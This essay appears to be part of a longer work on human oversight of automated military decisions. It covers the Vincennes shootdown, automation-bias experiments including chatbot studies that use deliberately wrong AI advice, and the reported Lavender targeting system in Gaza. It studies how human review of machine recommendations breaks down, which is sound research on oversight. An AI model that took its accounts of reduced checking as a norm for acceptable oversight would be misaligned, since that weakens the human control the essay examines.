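In 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked an American frigate, the USS Stark, and commanders now had clear instructions that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays to track many targets at once. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to do it.

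Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. His report, in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), is unusually informative because the ship's data tapes survived. He could compare Aegis's second-by-second record with what the crew said they had seen.

On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. At 10.17 local time, 27 minutes late, Iran Air flight 655 left for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that also housed fighter aircraft. The ship's crew labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the late departure.

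About three minutes into the flight, the sailor in charge of identification saw a military transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. The equipment's identification query did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, and the sailor had left it pointed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

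Somebody called out "F-14", and another operator attached that label to the track on the ship's large screens. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it.

Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. He held fire at that distance because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. In the last minute, the petty officer who passed tactical information around the room began to report that the aircraft was descending. Rogers fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

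| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, civilian code only | A military code, announced as a possible F-14 |
| 10.22 | 25 to 20 | 8,400 feet, rising to about 10,000 | One operator recalled a descent, but the ship's radio warning gave 10,000 feet |
| 10.23 | 15 | About 11,000 feet and climbing | One recalled 7,700 feet, another 11,000 |
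| 10.24, launch | 10 | 12,950 feet and climbing, 385 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |
| 10.24, impact | 8 | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. Once the petty officer was sure the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, even though his console would have shown the aircraft climbing.

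The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in the same area. American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges over the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft.

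After the F-14 report, ambiguous details seemed to confirm it. The aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings, but an airline pilot busy climbing after takeoff was probably not listening to the distress frequency. The aircraft was also three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, which Rogers thought odd for an airliner. It was still inside the corridor, which was 20 miles wide, but the ship's display showed the corridor as a single line.

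The error then passed up the chain of command. Rogers was occupied with the speedboats and a jammed gun, and relied on his air-warfare officer. That officer had the correct altitude on a readout in front of him but trusted the sailors' reports, and later said he had "no reason to doubt them". The large screens Rogers used could not show altitude. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's account, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached it independently.

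Scenario fulfilment is a plausible but unproven diagnosis. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have mixed up distance and altitude, or read out the shrinking distance and been misunderstood as giving the altitude. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, explores a possible mix-up of track numbers. The airliner's number had changed from 4474 to 4131 early in the flight. According to Fogarty's timeline, an operator called up the old number two minutes before the launch and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots the crew later reported, though this may be a coincidence.

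Some of the false readings may also have been errors of memory. Fogarty concluded that one controller's figure of 7,800 feet was the aircraft's height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

### Would the right altitude have saved the airliner?

Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it had decided the outcome. An aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and this one was heading for the ship from a military airfield without answering its warnings. Rogers had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes.

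Crowe has a point, because a correct altitude would not have shown that the aircraft was harmless. But Rogers had already waited once when a piece of evidence did not fit an attack, and a steady climb would have given him another reason to hesitate.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of them took it for a routine civilian flight, and their captain, David Carlson, judged it no threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, Carlson thought the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The Sides is an imperfect comparison, because it was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not flying towards it. Carlson later blamed the attitude aboard the Vincennes. He wrote that other officers called the ship "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint was "not her long suit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive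 in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*.

The false picture persisted after the engagement, when Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims. Fogarty nevertheless recommended no discipline. Crist wanted to censure the air-warfare officer privately, but Crowe and the defence secretary overruled him. The newspaper's editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* objected that the inquiry found no American at fault but blamed Iran for letting one of its scheduled flights use a recognised air corridor.

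The design of Aegis shares some of the blame for the shootdown of Iran Air 655, although Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators rather than the system. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but its designers had left altitude off the captain's main display and made operators move the identification query by hand. Fogarty recommended looking at both design choices, and Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

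### Two opposite lessons

Petrov's case supports giving people room to disagree with the machine. The satellites could register a flash of light, but it took a person to judge whether five missiles made sense as the start of a war. The case does not show that a person must always be able to overrule the machine, as his admirers conclude, because Petrov had no veto. He was early in a long chain of decisions, so we can learn little from his experience about a lone reviewer at the end of one.

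He also had relatively little to lose by dismissing the alarm. Had the attack been real, Soviet leaders would have had less warning, but if Podvig is right about their plans, they would still have retaliated once the first warheads exploded. By contrast, a captain who wrongly dismisses a real fighter may lose the ship.

People on the Vincennes already had the final say. The crew, not the ship's Aegis system, misidentified the aircraft as an F-14 and decided to fire. Being able to overrule a machine does not help when the machine is correct and its operators have stopped looking at it.

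The weakness of human judgement under stress is a fair reason to leave the altitude reading to a machine, but it is a much less clear reason to leave it the decision to fire. Most of the facts that worried Crowe were true, including that the aircraft was closing on the ship and had not replied. A system programmed to fire on any unidentified aircraft that did those things could have destroyed flight 655 even with perfect altitude data. In 1983, trusting the machine would have meant confirming an American attack that was not happening.

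Stress does not distinguish the two cases very well either, since Petrov said that his team was close to panic and that he froze for a few seconds. The difference was in what each side expected. Petrov expected an attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five looked wrong to him, while the Vincennes crew expected to be attacked and thought they saw an attack. Both set sensor data aside because of a prior belief, and "trust your judgement" would have been equally natural advice to either.

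Petrov at least knew that he was judging how reliable the computer's information was, as he later said. Nobody on the Vincennes seems to have noticed that the spoken reports disagreed with the readouts, although a glance at a console would have been enough. A machine could point out that kind of mismatch to its crew.

### Why one success is not a success rate

Petrov's story shows that one person caught a false alarm, though people often use it as evidence that others in his position would too. A reviewer who catches only 10% of errors still has a one in ten chance of catching the first one they meet, so a single success does little to rule out a low catch rate.

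The problem is made worse by which stories reach the public. Podvig says that false alarms were relatively common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 serious ones each reached a different officer, and that each officer had a 10% chance of recognising the error. The chance that at least one officer would recognise it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A safeguard that failed 90% of the time would therefore still probably produce at least one officer remembered as a hero, while few people would hear about the alarms that someone further up the chain had to catch.

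Petrov believed that his colleagues would have passed the alarm on, because they had learned to give and obey orders. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC. If he was right, the safeguard depended on which officer was on duty.

The Vincennes incident does not provide a failure rate either. People remember it because it ended in disaster, whereas the 150 earlier challenges that month appear only in an inquiry report. Fogarty recommended that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civilian codes, close to simulated attackers. The Navy could then have counted how many of these drones its crews shot down, which would have been better evidence than either incident.

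## Experiments on when people defer to machines

Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes each faced a single emergency. Experimenters can decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, put the same error in front of many people and count how many go along with it, which is closer to what Fogarty wanted from his target drones. Most participants have been students or members of the public, although one recent study tested future army officers.

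### Missing what the machine misses

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks an ambulance that the software failed to mark. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when an analyst approves a strike on a building that the software labels a barracks but the imagery shows to be a clinic.

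Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

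Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (about 65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. A likelier explanation than overconfidence in the aid is that checking takes effort, and the joystick task already needed constant attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment where 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work.

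Whether the aid helped depends on how one counts the mistakes. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but in the NASA report the aided group had the better total score, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. On the 88 events where the aid was right, aided students got 83.0 correct and unaided students 71.9. On the 12 where it was wrong, aided students got only 5.6 correct and unaided students 11.8. The aid therefore gained about 11 correct responses and lost about 6. If a mistake made when the aid was wrong did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as one made when it was right, the aid would do more harm than good. A missed button press does the same harm in either case, but a strike on the wrong building may be far worse than a missed target.

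### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify military aircraft. Participants checked each aircraft's features against a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder rounds, in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at it. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a team member, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

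People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. With AI advice, people who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right.

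The curve is real but shallow, and its upper end is based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Switching was also not always a mistake, because half of the advice was right. Better support for the theory comes from participants who had done badly in practice. The share of their switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one, rather than the reverse, rose with their background in AI from about 50% to nearly 70%.

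### The West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets will become army officers, but the study did not test serving officers. Its main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

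| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as predicted by a model of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was correct | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did on both measures. The measures differ mainly because the lower figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, while the higher figures come from the model, which uses only those rounds in which the AI was wrong. Even the higher figures understate how many errors would get through, because they leave out people whose own answer was already wrong and matched the AI's advice.

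The bottom row is meant to measure algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues conclude from the near-tie that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice. That conclusion is shaky because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The design would give 236 cadets about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would then count as averse to algorithms. Half of the advice was correct and few people in either group ever switched answers, so both groups would score a little under 50% whatever they thought of AI.

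The gap between cadets and the public on wrong advice is more convincing, but it may not come from training. Cadets were much better at the task, while the public did barely better than guessing during practice, so cadets had more reason to trust their own judgment. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. However, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI caused the gap.

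West Point also selects its students, and these cadets volunteered in return for a small bonus on their course marks. They took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more common. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped but say they cannot prove it. To find out, researchers would have to train one randomly chosen group of cadets and not another.

The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see benefits in it. But more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. An army would want roughly this combination of interest and doubt in a reviewer, whatever its source.

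### Reliance that fits the case

Fogarty found that the crew of the Vincennes overlooked data from Aegis, which had not identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. This contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who cite the incident as a case of algorithm aversion in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. However, earlier experiments reviewed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people do sometimes trust computers less than they should. Telling everyone to be more sceptical could therefore replace errors caused by too much trust with errors caused by too little.

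*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the usual aim as trust that matches the aid's actual reliability. To achieve this, an operator needs to know how reliable the system is in the case at hand, not just on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system labels vehicles as military or civilian and is right 90% of the time. An operator who always follows it will also be right 90% of the time. One who tries to match its reliability by overruling a random tenth of its labels will be right only 82% of the time, because most of the overruled labels were correct. Overruling helps only when the operator can tell which labels are doubtful, perhaps because the system is right 97% of the time in open country but 60% of the time in towns.

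### Advice from language models

Language models make this harder because they answer almost anything in the same fluent prose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people over three experiments. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got about 46% of the puzzles right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People with the chatbot got 71% right when its answers were correct and 31% right when its answers were wrong. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that across all three experiments, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled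 it 19.7% of the time.

People deferred to the chatbot far more than participants did in the aircraft test. One possible reason is that the aircraft participants had to give their own answer before seeing any advice, whereas people with the chatbot could ask it first. But the tasks differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

A reviewer should also be able to say that the evidence is too thin to decide. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline to answer, in five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and were chosen because the language model nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time,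 but people who could ask the AI declined only 6% of the time. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. People declined just as rarely when the advice appeared without their asking for it, as it would on most targeting screens.

The figures from Marcoccia and colleagues show that being given an answer can stop people from noticing that they do not know. This effect could be serious in a targeting cell, where the right response to weak evidence is often to wait and look again. The figures do not estimate how often AI misleads people, because the researchers set up the advice to fail.

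### What helps people catch errors

Designers often suggest that the machine should explain its answers. Experiments on this have had mixed results, and explanations can even make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation that points to the gun barrel in an image might therefore help an analyst, who can check the image, but a list of reasons drawn from databases the analyst cannot open probably would not help.

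Confidence displays have a similar weakness. In the aircraft test, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training, while the matched public group barely responded to the difference. The advice was right half the time under either description, so the label did not indicate how accurate it was. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but responding this way would help only if the armed forces ensured that such labels were accurate for the conditions in which the system was working. Even then, a record of past testing gives an operator little information about the particular aircraft on the screen.

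Making people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer has a better record. Researchers call this and similar techniques cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* reports that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. It also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three versions of forcing failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People may also abandon their first judgement after seeing the machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their own estimate across a 25% threshold to side with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38.

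In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to their mental workload. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and asking both questions brought no clear benefit. Participants still thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so an armed force that chose its safeguards based on operators' preferences might choose less effective ones.

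The evidence that holding people accountable makes them defer less to machines is weak. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put professional pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, in which case telling people they are accountable would not have the same effect. Money had a small effect in the film experiments. With ten cents at stake on each answer and a reminder before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, while people without AI declined 41% of the time.

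Skitka's NASA report also describes a test of training in which 144 students worked on the flight task, alone or in pairs. Students briefed in the ordinary way followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Those who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Neither telling students that they must check the aid nor showing the word "verify" beside each instruction made a clear difference. Adding a second person to watch the instruments did not help either, although that person also had arithmetic problems to do. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which are probably harder to train away because nothing on the screen prompts a check.

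Training may also be the wrong remedy when the design is at fault. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" leads organisations to favour training and new procedures, which do not address every reason people overlook what an alerting system fails to flag. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study that compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

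The most promising remedy is to tell people when the machine was wrong. Jones and colleagues had students discuss questions with a language model that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that when Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment for correct answers, participants overruled wrong answers far more often, although faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. Since payment alone had little effect in the film experiments,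 feedback may account for most of the improvement.

Commanders seldom learn soon after a strike whether the system's recommendation was right, and sometimes they never do. Planting known errors among real or simulated recommendations would give reviewers faster feedback, because they could learn within minutes that a target was false. The expected benefit is inferred from the feedback experiments and has not been tested. Planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, or reviewers would learn to recognize them. Using them in live operations would also require a reliable way to stop a planted target from reaching a weapon.

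### From the screen to the battlefield

These experiments can establish causes in a way that the inquiries into Patriot and the Vincennes could not. When researchers decide at random who gets an aid or when its advice is wrong, they can attribute the difference in errors to the aid. The experiments also show that people defer to machines even when they are not afraid, tired or watched by a superior officer. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they had perfectly accurate instruments in front of them, which most military reviewers cannot count on having.

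The percentages should not be applied to combat, because half of the advice in the aircraft test was wrong and no armed force would knowingly field a system that bad. A fielded system would make errors less often, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

The test also took cadets a median of 12 minutes, so it cannot show what happens after months of correct recommendations, or how skills fade in that time. Participants worked alone on a single image, with no commander waiting for a target and nobody's life at risk. Since they received advice in every round where they could change their answer, the test could not measure errors of omission.

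It is hard to say whether real combat would make people more or less likely to defer to machines. Higher stakes might make reviewers more careful, as small payments did in the film experiments, or make them afraid to overrule a warning about an incoming missile. Time pressure also had a mixed effect in the tumour study, where the rate of automation bias stayed at about 7% but the resulting errors were larger.

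Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and officers later in their careers. They also suggest laboratory studies of whole teams. Such studies would be even more useful if crews worked at their own consoles over several weeks, with only a few errors hidden among hundreds of correct recommendations.

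## Lavender in Gaza: approval in seconds

Participants in the aircraft experiments had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each picture, and their mistakes harmed nobody. An Israeli intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each man whose home he cleared for bombing in Gaza. He was one of six intelligence officers interviewed for Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. All six spoke anonymously and had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects their central claims.

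### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army's rules allowed it to kill at home, even with civilians nearby. Analysts had to cross-check the evidence of the person's role, find the house and establish when the person was in it. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, citing the Guardian's interviews, adds that several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off. After 7 October, according to the officers, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. The list grew from dozens of people to tens of thousands, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

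The officers said that Lavender filled this gap. The software used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and searched for them in everyone else. It rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Abraham does not give Lavender's full list of inputs, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

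Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, call the method positive-unlabeled learning. The software starts with a small number of confirmed militants and a large population of unconfirmed status, then measures how closely each person resembles the confirmed cases. The score therefore measures resemblance, and a person with a high score becomes a target only when somebody chooses a threshold and treats everyone above it as a militant. Four of the officers Abraham interviewed said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, and one, a senior officer called B., said this was the peak of a number that "changed all the time".

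About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. To verify a junior suspect's identity, officers only had to check that the target was a man, since the groups' military wings have no women. B. could usually tell from a voice. He did dozens of these checks a day, at about 20 seconds each, and felt he had "zero added value as a human".

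Later writers have made the 20-second figure sound better established than it is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, refers to "documented cases" of officers approving outputs that quickly, but in Abraham's article the figure comes from one officer. The claim that officers checked only whether a target was male or female has broader support, because Abraham attributes it to several sources.

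B. said the checks shrank once officers saw that Lavender was "getting it right" most of the time. People in the automation bias experiments also stopped checking, but they did so of their own accord. If the officers' accounts are accurate, the army made reduced checking the rule in Gaza.

### What the 90% figure covers

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed. A random sample of several hundred names can estimate the error rate to within three or four percentage points, but only for the list the staff sampled. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". People with lower scores are more likely to be misidentified. B. also said that broader definitions brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

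Abraham also writes that the sample was checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which is looser than membership of its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a civilian who worked for it might have counted as a correct result. According to a source who worked with Lavender's data scientists, the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the software would have learned to treat some civilians' patterns of communication as suspicious.

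Checking the target's sex could not catch most of these errors. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a suspect gave his phone to a son, a brother or "just a random man". That man's voice would have passed the check, so even an alert reviewer would have caught almost none of the errors involving civilian men.

B. nevertheless defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief can distort judgement, so this is a reasonable point. But the officers gave no error rate for human analysts, and Lavender should be compared with the process it replaced, a slow cross-check by several people, rather than with a grieving soldier working alone.

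### The Israeli military's reply

In its first reply, published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said Lavender does not list operatives whom the army may attack, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

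The IDF (2024) sets out its procedure in a longer account from June 2024, last updated in October 2026. An analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. Each attack requires its own assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. Under the procedure, a person's presence in Lavender can't be the sole basis for treating them as a target. The same applies to suggestions from Habsora, or "the Gospel", a companion system that points analysts towards buildings and other objects. The IDF argues that both tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error. It told the Washington Post, whose investigation the NZ Herald republished, that if anything they had "minimised collateral damage".

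If officers followed this procedure, B.'s 20 seconds were one step in a longer process. His account is partly consistent with that, because he said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage.

The IDF pressed the point in October 2026, after the release of NAZA, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers for the film, mostly intelligence officers. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the IDF's answer that such people usually know only the early stages of targeting. The IDF also said that its directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), it complained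 that the film cites no military records and gives no dates or places for the strikes it describes.

These are serious objections. Nearly everything outsiders know about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts, as *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes. NAZA adds less independent confirmation than its 24 interviews suggest, because Abraham worked on both projects and had already published some of the film's testimony in his articles. Woodcock and Rehak also rely on journalists' reports.

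But in most of its reply, the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate if the army stopped following its own rules under pressure. In its long account, the IDF does not say how much time analysts spent on each name or how many they rejected. A. and B., who described the civilian limits, both worked in target operation rooms, which suggests they saw more than the first stage.

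The IDF's denial that it uses a system to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the colonel who headed Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, while stressing that people make the decisions. The colonel may have been describing a system other than Lavender, but it was still the kind the IDF says it does not use.

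According to The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post found that senior army officers had debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems.

The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. One, E., said the army bombed junior suspects on a large scale for only a week or two, at the start of the war. That is hard to reconcile with the others' claim that the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks in. By April 2024, the officers said, the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes.

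### The time budget

Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. These totals illustrate the scale of the job, not what happened, since the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked. The last column below assumes that analysts work ten-hour shifts every day for 30 days.

| Time per person | Total for 37,000 people | Analysts needed to finish in 30 days |
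|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 62 |
| 10 hours | 370,000 hours | 1,234 |

Spending half an hour on each person would take sixty-two trained analysts, a heavy demand in wartime but probably not beyond a national intelligence service. One officer who defended the use of Lavender's lists said that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The officer seems to be describing a judgement about what the check was worth more than a shortage of staff.

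The ten-hour row is a guess at how long a thorough investigation of the older kind would take. An army that required such an investigation for every name would have to accept a much shorter list.

### Choices made before the reviewer saw a name

Commanders had settled much of the outcome before B. reviewed a target. Kahn and colleagues point out that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people score above 90 and 95% of them are militants, while another 1,000 score between 80 and 90 and only 70% of them are. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would double the list but raise the number of wrong names from 50 to 350. The reviewer would see the same kind of entry on the same screen and might not know that the threshold had changed.

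The limit on civilian deaths mattered at least as much. Two officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 for each junior suspect. B. said that the limit dropped to five after a week, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" when a whole family was at home, and that it then went up again. If so, a suspect at home with eight relatives could be bombed one week and not the next, with no change in the evidence against him. The IDF says its directives never granted a fixed allowance of this kind.

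Commanders also chose how to count the civilians. The officers described software that estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had supposedly left, a house of ten would count as five, within even the strictest limit B. mentioned, although all ten might still be inside. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

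The demand for speed came from the top, according to Ben Daniel's opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), which retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. The answer was that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000. That total covers targets of every kind, so it cannot show how much Lavender contributed, but it fits B.'s memory of superiors shouting for more. Another officer said that when attacks declined, he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative to a system that tracked when suspects came home.

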